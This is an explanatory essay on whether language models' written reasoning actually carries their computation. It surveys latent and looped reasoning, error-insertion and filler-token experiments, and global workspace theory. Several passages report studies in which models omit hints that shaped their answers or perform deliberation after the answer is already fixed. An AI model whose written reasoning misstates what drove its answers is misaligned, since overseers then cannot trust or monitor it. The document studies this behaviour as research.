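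Feeding back hidden states carries more information from one step to the next than writing tokens does, and it leaves no text to read. It does not make the chain longer than writing the same number of tokens would. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, 20 such passes would raise the opaque depth of the 60-layer model from 4,920 to 98,400, far above that of any open model that reasons in writing.

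Newer designs separate how much information a model passes between steps from how readable that information is. Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer (2026) writes ordinary tokens but also passes a continuous state from step to step, so a long chain of reasoning can bypass the text. Abstract chain of thought, also from 2026, adds new tokens that have no meaning in human language. These tokens carry about as little information as ordinary writing, but people can't simply read them.

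Google's DiffusionGemma is harder to classify because it drafts many tokens in parallel and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot read what passes between rounds, and 1.1 times if they can. The computation is the same in both cases, so the measure depends heavily on a judgement about which steps people can interpret.

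In theory, loops have an advantage over written steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that written steps allow in the same number of rounds, and strictly more when the number of rounds grows only logarithmically. One likely reason is that a loop can update the states at every position in each round, while writing adds only one token. The advantage should matter most for problems where many things change at once, such as the pack of cards.

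It is less clear whether models benefit from this in practice. Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) object in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* that Coconut still has to produce its states one after another. Their alternative, Reasoning in Memory, adds fixed blocks of special tokens after the question, and the model processes them all in a single pass. They first train the model to predict the next written step of a solution after each block, then to predict the final answer. Once trained, the model no longer writes the steps.

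GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models trained with Reasoning in Memory on grade-school problems did as well as existing latent-reasoning methods or better on GSM8K and a harder variant. This is surprising if those methods benefit from looping because it adds serial depth, since the extra tokens in Reasoning in Memory add none. They give the model more positions to work in, but no chain can be longer than the number of layers. Perhaps these problems have so few steps that they fit into one pass after suitable training, or perhaps Coconut and similar methods don't make good use of the depth they have. Testing on problems with much longer chains would help to decide between these explanations, because a single pass should eventually fail on them.

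The blocks help only because the model has been trained to use them. Aichberger and Hochreiter cite earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, who found that adding meaningless filler tokens, which give a model more room to compute, did not improve its answers.

It isn't publicly known how far the largest commercial models have moved towards loops. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may be a looped transformer. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Both could be true, since running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once. Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, as Sheffield and colleagues think possible.

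## Whether the written steps carry the computation

A model that writes 21 as the first step of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 can use it in the remaining steps, but it doesn't have to. Opus 4.5 answers 49 with no written steps, so a similar model might write out a correct calculation without using it to get the answer.

A written step is causally used if changing it changes the later steps and the answer accordingly. If someone changes the 21 to 24 and the model answers 55, it has doubled 24 and added 7. If it answers 12, the change has affected its answer, but there is no sign that it calculated with the 24.

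A model can write a true or plausible step without using it. 4 + 17 is 21 whether or not the model uses that result, and a plausible step would read the same if the model had ignored it. A model can also use a false step. Sometimes a model may write a step after it has settled on an answer. Such a step can't have helped produce the answer, though it may still correctly describe how the model got there.

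### One wrong number

Suppose a model has written "4 + 17 = 21". A researcher changes this to "4 + 17 = 24", deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. There are three possible outcomes, one of which takes two forms.

| Outcome | What the model writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carried forward | 24 × 2 = 48, 48 + 7 = 55 | 55 |
| Silently corrected in the next step | 21 × 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49 | 49 |
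| Silently corrected in the answer only | 24 × 2 = 48, 48 + 7 = 55 | 49 |
| Openly corrected | Wait, 4 + 17 is 21, not 24. 21 × 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49 | 49 |

If the error carries forward, the model used the written number. It might still have been able to work out 21 by itself, but followed the written number when the two disagreed.

If the model silently corrects the error, it had another route to the answer. It may have added 4 and 17 again, or it may have read the 21 from its internal states at the equals sign, which the researcher did not change. The correction shows that the written step was not necessary, but the model might still have used the written 21 if it had been correct, because a system with two routes to the same answer can get it right when either one fails.

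If the model corrects the error in writing, it must have read the 24 and compared it with something. The wrong step then affected the text but not the answer. To find out whether the model used the new 21, the researcher would have to change it too.

### The tests of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used four tests that later work has built on. Their main 175-billion-parameter model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing roughly four sentences of reasoning before each answer.

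In one experiment, a language model was given only the first few sentences of its written reasoning and asked for the answer. Having the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

The researchers had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake. One question says that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of everyone owns at least four. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model being tested calculated 6%, which is correct for the changed figure. This was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%. The eight sets, ranked by how much the model relied on its reasoning, came out in almost the same order as when the researchers cut the chain short.

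In the paraphrasing test, a model that was not given the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit of reasoning did not come from information hidden in the exact wording. The test can't show whether the model used the content, because rewording a step that the model ignores would not change accuracy either.

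Finally, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model the same number of extra tokens but no content. Accuracy did not improve, and on some tasks it fell slightly.

Lanham and colleagues also found that on a set of logic questions, written reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. On sums of two to sixteen numbers, the written steps changed the answer less often in larger models and on easier sums. We would expect this if written steps matter most when a model can't do the task silently, as the theory of serial depth suggests.

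### Wrong steps in newer models

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) repeated the error test on a much larger scale. Besides the grade-school problems of GSM8K, they used exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer, which they counted as carrying the error forward.

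| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, a reasoning model | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

In BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic task, Gemma carried wrong numbers forward in 64.5% of cases and Llama in about 78%. The size of the error made little difference, as adding one to a number had almost the same effect as doubling it and adding three.

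Jia and Mu conclude that models use written steps more when a task is hard for them, and they attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to difficulty. But the kind of error also mattered greatly in multistep arithmetic, where false statements in words carried forward in only 18.6% of cases. Tasks can also be hard for different reasons. Within MMLU, errors carried forward in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in "global facts", a subject that presumably depends more on knowledge than on long calculation. In "global facts", the model may be accepting a confident statement about something it hasn't learned. The arithmetic results are better evidence that a model uses a written intermediate result in the next step.

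Some of the labels are also uncertain. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, human judges found that the error carried forward in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Silent and open correction were even harder to tell apart. The language model that sorted the remaining cases labelled between 4% and 89% of them as silent, depending on its instructions.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the thinking of four reasoning models. On GSM8K, three of the models, all versions of DeepSeek-R1, reached the right answer in 55 to 78% of cases even though their thinking had ended in a wrong result, and they openly corrected the error in less than 6%. In one case, the thinking ended with $20, but the model answered $18. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, openly recovered in 42.7% of cases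 on GSM8K and 81.9% on harder problems. Models trained to reason at length can therefore differ in how they handle a wrong step.

Phan and colleagues think that the models silently detect the error. To test whether the models instead ignored their thinking and solved the problem again from the question, the researchers hid the question from them at the end. The models still recovered, but their thinking may have contained enough of the question's numbers for them to start again.

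Recovery was much rarer when the models made the mistakes themselves. By the paper's figures for GSM8K, models answered correctly only about 5 to 11% of the time when their own thinking ended in a wrong result. Researchers mostly insert errors into problems the model can solve, while the model's own errors occur on problems it finds hard. Tests with inserted errors may therefore understate how much a model's answers depend on the text in problems where it most needs to write out its steps.

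A model's internal states can also indicate an error that the model doesn't correct. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from these states whether a model's reasoning was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, the classifier ranked the correct one higher 95% of the time, and 79% of the time after only the first step. Yet the models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when they were wrong and 4.87 when they were right. Four attempts to use this signal to repair the answers failed. But Phan and colleagues made models better at detecting mistakes by amplifying a similar signal. Detecting a mistake may be easier than finding the right answer.

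### Sentences that steer the rest

Changing a number tests whether the model uses that number, but a chain also contains plans, doubts and checks. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence affects what follows. They went back to the point just before a sentence, had the model continue 100 times, and kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They then compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence:

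importance = *D*_KL[ *p*(answer | different sentence) ‖ *p*(answer | original sentence) ].

*D*_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are the same.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that reversed an earlier step, mattered more than calculations. But when the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations changed the answer most. Both results can be true because a model that has decided what to calculate will probably reach the same number even if someone removes one sentence of the calculation. The answer may still depend on that number.

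In one problem, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started from the rule that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The thirteenth sentence of its reasoning introduced a new plan, to convert the number to decimal first. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, the correct answer. The model then flagged the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic, and found that it had counted a leading zero. Sentence 13 greatly raised the chance of a correct answer, although it contained no result. A test that made the model answer right after that sentence would have missed this effect, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

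Bogdan and colleagues based their main results on only 20 reasoning traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, though they also tried their methods on other reasoning models. They chose problems that the main model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a change of plan can most affect the answer.

Other work also finds that some steps matter much more than others. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) proposes a measure called the *True-Thinking Score* and suggests that only a small share of steps affect the answer, mixed in with steps that do almost nothing. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), keeping only the intermediate results did not reduce performance, but replacing some of those results with random values changed the output. A chain of thought can therefore carry a calculation even if most of its words are unnecessary.

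### What the text leaves out

Some researchers have studied whether a model's written steps include everything that influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed this bias, but the written steps contained other reasons for them.

Reasoning models can also leave out what influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by putting hints about the answer in the question. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, in many settings the models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time, though in some settings they did so much more often. The rate also depends on which text is checked. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5% of thinking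 texts acknowledged a hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that users see.

These omissions show that the text is incomplete, but the steps in it may still affect the answer. A hint that a professor favours option B could lead a model to write a biased argument for B, and that argument could then determine the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes finding where a hint acts by having the model continue from different points in its reasoning. If the hint works through the text, the answers should shift after the sentences that the hint made more likely.

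### Dots in place of steps

If a model does as well with dots as with written steps, it doesn't need the content of the steps. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, later showed that a transformer can learn to use them. They trained a small four-layer transformer to say whether any three items in a list of digit strings add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, the last three items in the list 01, 10, 73, 27 do. The model learned to answer perfectly with dots but did poorly without them.

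This problem suits dots because the model can add different pairs at different dots at the same time, then look for a matching third item. To teach the model to use dots, Pfau and colleagues had to train it on worked solutions that listed the sums of the pairs. Worked solutions whose later steps depended on earlier results did not teach it to use dots.

Some large models now benefit from filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that Greenblatt found 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. In the paper's own experiments, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well, but only when they came after the question.

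These equations require several dependent steps, and filler can't increase the maximum number of steps the model can chain together. The readouts suggest that filler helps the model make better use of its layers. With dots as filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered directly, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Copying the internal states at the dots from one problem into another changed the answer in about 35% of cases, but the model gave the answer to the problem the states came from in only 6% of cases.

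The benefit of filler varies by model and task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found the largest gains in Gemini 3 and Claude Opus models on arithmetic tasks, and no significant gain in GLM-5. *Think Fast* (2026) found no overall effect across a range of benchmarks, although repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and the Opus models. Filler probably helps only with certain kinds of problem. Experiments on what written steps contribute should still compare them with filler of the same length, because a comparison with an immediate answer would also include any benefit from the extra positions.

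### Answers that are ready before the reasoning ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two large reasoning models, partway through their reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to read the answer from the model's internal states. They also made the model answer immediately, and used another language model to check whether the text so far indicated an answer.

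On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by "New World Order", the probe estimated that the model was over 90% confident in its eventual answer before it wrote anything. The model then went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

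Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and of the text reader rose, with a score of 0 meaning that they rose at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227. Even on MMLU, some of the reasoning mattered. In a question about Python, the probe predicted an answer that was right for an older version of the language until the model wrote about the difference between the versions. The researchers also found that expressions of doubt or sudden insight were about half as frequent in responses where the probe was confident throughout.

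Answers to mathematics problems also often stop changing early in the reasoning. In *Settle* (2026), 84 to 88% of attempts at a set of competition-style problems reached a correct answer that then stayed the same, typically 19 to 32% of the way through. In *Concise-9B* (2026), about two thirds of the thinking in correct attempts and 59% in incorrect ones came after the answer had stopped changing. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that many answers never changed, but it did not test much larger models or much longer reasoning.

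If a model's answer is fixed a fifth of the way through its written reasoning, the rest is unnecessary for reaching that answer, but the model may have needed everything in the first fifth. To find out whether the model had the answer before reasoning, researchers have to test it before the first written step, as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does with a probe. They also have to check whether the model has already written the answer down, so *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracks how often the correct answer already appears in the text kept after truncation.

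Some decisions form late in the reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe predicted a model's decision hardly better than the input text alone allowed during at least the first three quarters of the reasoning, but almost perfectly at the end. However, a probe at the end may only be detecting what the model has just written. An answer that a probe can detect early may also not be final, since the model might abandon it if someone inserted a convincing error. Probing for early answers and inserting errors on the same questions would show how often an early answer survives contrary text.

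### Two routes in models and people

These results suggest that a model often has two routes to an answer, one through the text and one through its internal states. Jia and Mu cite Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found that models follow the written procedure and a shortcut at the same time, and that the two come together in later layers. People also overlap operations they should do in order, as when they start comparing a digit with five before they finish adding two.

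However, the second route affects people and models differently. In people, the early comparison uses the wrong number and can pull them towards a wrong answer. In the experiments on models, the silent route usually produces the right answer even though the written steps are wrong. Part of this difference comes from the experiments, because researchers corrupt the model's chain but give people a task in which the direct route is misleading. A closer comparison would give a model correct written steps for a question with a tempting wrong answer, such as 20 for the number of binary digits in the hexadecimal number 66666. If the silent route influenced the model as it does people, the model would give 20 a higher probability than other wrong answers, even after reading every step that leads to 19.

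## Whether written reasoning has the structure of successive queries

Suppose a model has to add two to 4, then double the result if it is larger than five and subtract one if it is not. It might write "4 + 2 = 6. That is larger than 5, so 6 × 2 = 12." According to workspace theorists, a person doing this mentally puts the 6 in the global workspace and calls on one mental process after another. The argument that the model's written reasoning has the same structure goes like this:

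1. The model posts an intermediate result by writing it down.
2. Its later processing has access to that result.
3. Different circuits or tools take the result up.
4. The result and the goal determine which of them works next.
5. The cycle repeats, in whatever order the task requires.
6. This is what it means to query modules in succession, so written reasoning has the structure that the theory attributes to the brain.

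If the first five statements are all true of one system, the conclusion is hard to deny, because the successive-query condition requires little else except a limit on what the store can hold.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution that brains and machines both arrive at when they have to chain reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on their own processing. But the resemblance could also come from the text that language models learn from, which was written by people who, if the theory is right, have a workspace. A model could learn to write like someone who queries one process after another without having those processes itself.

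### What later steps can reach

The tests with inserted errors show that models often use the results they write down, mainly on problems that are hard for them. On easy problems, the model may have the answer before it writes the first step, and the written steps are then closer to a report of that answer than to intermediate results. The argument can therefore apply only to some written reasoning.

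Where the model does use a written 6, attention gives it access to both the 6 and the earlier internal states. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model's workspace therefore doesn't have to maintain its contents from one token to the next, as human working memory does. They see a human parallel in some researchers' proposal that people store items in temporary changes to the connections between neurons, where the items stay inactive until a cue reactivates them. The counting network of Zylberberg and colleagues stored its numbers this way, and this kind of memory is mathematically related to attention in transformers. But language models probably rely on it much more than people do, so the contents of their workspace may change more abruptly.

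Broadcast is a stronger condition than access, because in the traditional theory the workspace sends its content to every module. In the external commentary that Anthropic published, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues say it is unclear what broadcast would mean in a system without clear modules, since many circuits might neither read the workspace nor belong to a module that does.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *A Case for AI Consciousness* that the traditional requirement is too strict. They imagine giving a conscious system one more module, which can send information to the workspace but receives none back. It seems absurd that this addition would make the system unconscious, so they require only that the workspace reach "sufficiently many" modules. For chaining, we can reach a similar conclusion without relying on intuitions about consciousness. Only the comparing process needs to receive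 the 6 in order to compare it with 5. A system that has to combine its operations in new orders needs wider access, because any of its processes might have to use the 6 next.

### One network, many jobs

The weakest claim in the argument is that different processors take up the result. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules outside the J-space. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues suggest that a language model may instead consist of many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and in how closely they are connected. Shared representations could influence all these circuits without coordinating them as a workspace is supposed to.

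One reply is that global workspace theory does not require strict modules. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that when someone tries to recall ancient Chinese philosophers, some process finds their names without also bringing up German philosophers, rock bands and dog breeds. He considers this enough isolation to call the process a module. Parts of a language model might meet this standard. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude, it named a French author but kept writing fluent Spanish, so continuing a text and answering a question about it must be at least partly separate processes. A similar result for the steps of a calculation would support the argument much more, for example if the model could still subtract after researchers disabled doubling.

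Another objection is that every token goes through the same stack of layers, whether the model is adding, comparing or writing a comma. But a brain also uses a single network for every step of a sum. The relevant question in both cases is whether different parts of the network perform different steps. This comparison answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't show that a model has such parts.

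*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, a preprint that Izak Tait posted in January 2026, includes a rule that repeated calls to the same model with different prompts count as separate processors only if they have distinct states, interfaces or causal roles. By this rule, a model doesn't call a separate checker just by writing "let me check this". Tait applies the rule to MAGUS, a system in which several "agents" work together through a shared text, and gives it only partial credit because many of the agents are one model playing different roles.

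Some models do have separate parts and a mechanism that selects among them. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, some layers contain many subnetworks called experts, and a gate activates only a few of them for each token. Tait gives this limited credit because the gate selects computation rather than the contents of a workspace. But a system making successive queries has to select its next computation. A mixture-of-experts model would have both separate processors and a choice between them if its experts did recognisably different operations and the gate responded to intermediate results. Tait worked from published descriptions of the models, which don't settle whether either condition holds.

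### What determines the next step

One can test whether a written result affects the choice of the next operation by changing the result and seeing whether the model does something different. Some of the experiments with inserted errors did this, although for another purpose. When Phan and colleagues put mistakes into the thinking of Qwen3-4B, it usually corrected them openly on the harder problems. It would otherwise have gone on calculating, so the wrong number changed the next operation to checking. The versions of DeepSeek-R1 in the same study rarely made such corrections on grade-school problems. Models therefore differ in how far a surprising result can redirect them. The experiment doesn't show whether separate circuits do the calculating and the checking.

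The goal can also affect how a model uses the same content within a single forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache proposed adapting a psychology test in which people must hold back an automatic response. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France without naming it, and asked for either that country or a different one. When they removed the vector for France from the earlier workspace layers, Claude could still name France when asked to, but when asked for a different country, it mistakenly answered France about five times as often. Removing the vector from the later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

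Dehaene and Naccache compare the role of the early J-space in this task to that of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people and other primates suppress strong habitual responses. The result also suggests that the model can name France by a more direct route, but needs France in the J-space first to avoid naming it. This fits the distinction workspace theorists draw between automatic and deliberate processing. The result is weaker evidence for a choice between processors, since the same circuits might produce "France" in one case and suppress it in the other.

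Within a pass, a model may also do some of its work before the result is needed. In the external commentary that Anthropic published, Neel Nanda discusses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Earlier research suggests that the model retrieves facts about Jordan, including basketball and Chicago, as soon as it has processed his surname, before it reaches the word "sport". A later position then selects "basketball".

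This is similar to a workspace that makes information available to all modules and accepts the relevant answer, except that the answers are ready before the question. It works well for a stored fact about a person but much less well for a chain, because a process that doubles a result can't start until that result exists. Two lookups or calculations count as successive queries only if the second comes after the first and uses its result.

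### Calling a tool

The argument is strongest when the processors are separate programs. Many language models can use tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a booking system. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the surrounding software runs the program and adds its output to the text, and the model continues from there.

Suppose a user asks a model for a train ticket to Lyon if it costs no more than 80 euros, and otherwise for a bus ticket. The model calls a program that looks up train fares. The program returns 95 euros, so the model calls another program that searches for buses. If the fare had been 60 euros, the model would have called the program that books trains. The software doesn't fix the order of the calls, and the model can't work it out until it has the fare.

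The modules in this case are easy to identify because they are programs that run their own code, and one can switch off the bus search without affecting the fare lookup. An experimenter can also test choice and use by changing the 95 to 60 before the model reads it. If the model then books the train and reports a price of 60 euros, the result has determined both which program ran next and what the model did with the number. To test the influence of the goal, the experimenter can leave the fare at 95 and raise the user's limit to 100. Tait recommends this kind of test, which changes the goal but not the inputs.

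But the tools don't receive a broadcast. The fare program gets only a destination and a date, not the rest of the conversation. A model with tools literally queries processors one after another, but it lacks the general availability of information that is supposed to make such queries possible in the brain.

Tool use also doesn't settle how the model itself works, because it shows only that the whole system, including the programs, can have separate processors. The network still selects the next program, which again raises the question of whether it uses separate circuits to do so. If the software always ran the fare lookup, the bus search and the booking in the same order, the system would be no more flexible than an assembly line.

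In a preprint, Tait rates both this wider system and the model alone on six markers of a workspace, from "absent" to "strong". Tait rates base models (the networks without tools or added memory) "partial" on shared availability, on having several processes that can use the shared content independently, and on selection. They are rated "weak" on limited capacity and "absent" on lasting memory and on goals that guide selection. With tools and a memory that carries over between conversations, GPT rises to "partial" on the last two.

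The general pattern is plausible, but the individual ratings are less reliable. Tait rates Claude and Gemini lower for independent processes with tools than without them, although adding tools doesn't remove any circuits from the network. Tait also had little access to what happens inside the models and acknowledges this as the main limitation. Tait rated goals "absent" in base models because they have no explicit goal beyond the prompt. The later experiment on avoiding "France" shows that an instruction in the prompt can change how a model uses the contents of its J-space, so that rating now looks too low, at least for a model like Claude.

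### Language agents

A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to observe, remember, plan and act. Such agents were already widely used when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described them as especially interesting for the study of artificial consciousness. Their main example is a set of agents that Park and colleagues built to live in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent records its observations, beliefs and plans as sentences in one long memory. When it has to act, a retrieval function selects sentences by how recent, important and relevant they are.

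Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think these agents do not have a global workspace. The agents lack separate modules that work in parallel, and everything enters the memory without competition. The retrieval function is a bottleneck of sorts, but it limits what leaves the memory rather than what enters it.

They then describe an agent that would qualify, with separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. From time to time, a function selects, say, 50 sentences as candidates for a central workspace. Ten are the most important observations, and the other 40 are the beliefs, desires and plans that score highest on importance, relevance and recency. The workspace combines what it takes in, makes it consistent, and sends the results back to the modules for beliefs and for desires and plans. They say all of this was possible with 2024 technology, without changing the language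 model.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design would be a workspace in several respects, but it isn't clear that it would query modules in succession. The state of the workspace influences what enters it next, but the paths are fixed in advance. When the agent plans, for instance, information always goes from the modules for beliefs and desires to the workspace and then back to the module for desires and plans. An unexpected belief could change the plan without changing which module works next. Their four conditions omit the requirement of successive queries that Butlin, Long and colleagues included, so a system could meet all four and still follow a fixed sequence.

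*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* rates this agent "strong" on all six markers. The rating is generous, because Tait defines "strong" as requiring evidence that holds up under several kinds of test, and the agent's inventors only ask readers to imagine it. The rating is better understood as a prediction about what the agent would do if someone built it.

### The text as the workspace

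A system that queries its processors in succession needs somewhere to keep the intermediate results. The most obvious place is the text, which holds the 6. Every later pass can read the text, and a person can change it to see what happens.

A text that keeps every past step hardly seems to be a bottleneck, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would reply that a workspace doesn't have to be small. They say that someone whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would become "superconscious", not unconscious. Such a person could presumably still do chained arithmetic, and probably better than other people.

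A small store has the advantage for chaining that old results disappear from it. When a 6 replaces a 4, later steps can't use the 4 by mistake. In a text, the 4 remains, along with any earlier mistakes, so the model has to use attention to select the right number each time it reads. The weights that an attention head gives to different positions add up to one, so more weight on the 6 leaves less for everything else. Each head can therefore concentrate on only part of the text at a time, even though all the earlier results are still there.

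Each forward pass also adds only one token to the context, which resembles competition for a place in the workspace, where one item wins at a time. However, the selected token doesn't displace anything, and the user's prompt enters the context without competing.

A more basic problem is that a text does nothing by itself. If the text is the workspace, the processors that read it are the successive forward passes, which are all runs of the same network. One has to look inside the passes to find different processors, and there the written 6 is only one of many things the circuits work with.

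### The J-space, with the text as notes

The J-space is a better candidate in this respect because circuits inside the network read it directly. If it is the workspace, the text would be like the forgetful person's notes on paper, which are outside the writer's workspace. A written 6 has to pass through the model's lower layers before it can appear in the J-space.

It is uncertain to what extent even the J-space is a workspace. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues see only some signs that its contents form a single stream, and a full workspace would also have to connect modules. Dehaene and Naccache add that the J-space shares all its units with the rest of the model's activity, whereas their theory predicts specialised neurons in the brain. They attribute this difference to the physical constraints on brains and think it matters little for what machines can do.

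In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, Izak Tait rejects the comparison altogether. Tait argues that a global workspace requires units that work in parallel, compete to submit information, and receive the winning content back for another round. Tait considers this impossible in a standard transformer, where information only moves forward during a pass, and describes the J-space as a working memory that holds information while the layers process it. Nanda also calls it a kind of working memory but takes no position on whether it is a workspace.

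Tait is right that nothing returns to an earlier layer during a pass, but the attention heads in each layer do work in parallel, as Tait writes in the preprint. A chain of operations also doesn't always have to return to an earlier process. If the task is to add two to 4 and then compare the result with five, the 6 only has to reach a comparing process in a higher layer, without returning to the process that added.

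A model can't return to an earlier layer within a pass, which matters when a chain needs the same operation twice. If a model has to add, compare and add again in one pass, and its circuit for adding is in layer 40, it can't reuse that circuit after the comparison finishes in layer 55. It needs another one in a later layer. Chateau-Laurent's spiking model had the same problem in its longest chains, which used a separate adding processor for every step. Gurnee and colleagues observe that a network without loops can do anything a looped one can for as many steps as it has layers. It can even do more, since its layers can all differ, while a loop repeats the same ones. But this describes what such networks can do in principle. Training would still have to produce the extra copies, and the number of layers limits how long the chain can be.

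### The loop between the two

The remaining possibility is that the text and the J-space work as one system. The J-space holds what the model is working on, the model writes down a result, and the next passes bring that result back into the J-space. The result can then reach any circuit again, including one that the last pass had already gone through.

Gurnee and colleagues think it reasonable to see writing and rereading as one way a model computes with its workspace. They set no fixed limit on the number of steps, but note that the narrow token channel interrupts the processing at regular intervals. A person, by contrast, can hold a thought and develop it over many cycles without putting it into words. Dehaene and Naccache likewise find recurrent activity "largely absent" from the model, but say that a model does contain a dynamic loop while it produces text. They point out that a model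 asked to talk to itself produces a stream of words, which they call a partial analogy to mind wandering, and that removing the J-space disrupts this stream.

An early result suggests that Claude needs its J-space to make use of what is in the text. The experiment is modeled on trace conditioning, a test in which an animal has to connect two stimuli across a gap. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the research on the J-space, proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that "river" always comes last if "violin" came first, with a varying number of other words in between. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results indicate that removing the J-space makes the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words are adjacent, even though "violin" is in the text in both cases and attention can reach it equally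 well.

However, the loop probably doesn't always go through the J-space. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says that the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently and using correct grammar. A model may therefore write down a very familiar step, such as 2 + 2 = 4, without using the J-space. The loop better describes reasoning that is difficult for the model, which is also where written steps matter most.

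A further objection is that a model's network is idle between tokens, whereas the brain's loops keep its workspace active. Dehaene and Naccache note that a model therefore can't show the patterns of spontaneous activity that occur in a resting brain and that sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury disrupt.

For chaining, though, a result only has to remain available until the next operation uses it. If someone stops a model after it has written the 6 and restarts it from the same state an hour later, it can continue the calculation, whereas a person who stopped thinking about the sum for an hour would probably have forgotten the 6. The idle network is a good reason to doubt that a model's workspace maintains its contents the way the brain's does, but it doesn't interrupt the sequence of queries.

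The objection that the text is outside the system, as paper is outside a person, is weaker here than it was for the J-space alone. A person can do a short sum without paper and can look away from the sheet. An ordinary language model has to work from its text in every pass, and has no other way to get a result from its highest layers back to its lowest. This makes it hard to leave the text out of a description of how such a model completes a long calculation.

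The table gives the verdicts for the three candidates and for a loop that also includes tools.

| Part | Text as workspace | J-space, with text as notes | Loop of text and J-space | Loop with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | no, the same network each time | unproven | unproven | yes |
| Store | yes, but hardly limited | probably, for one pass | yes | yes |
| Choice | in some models | weak evidence | in some models | yes, if the model picks the tool |
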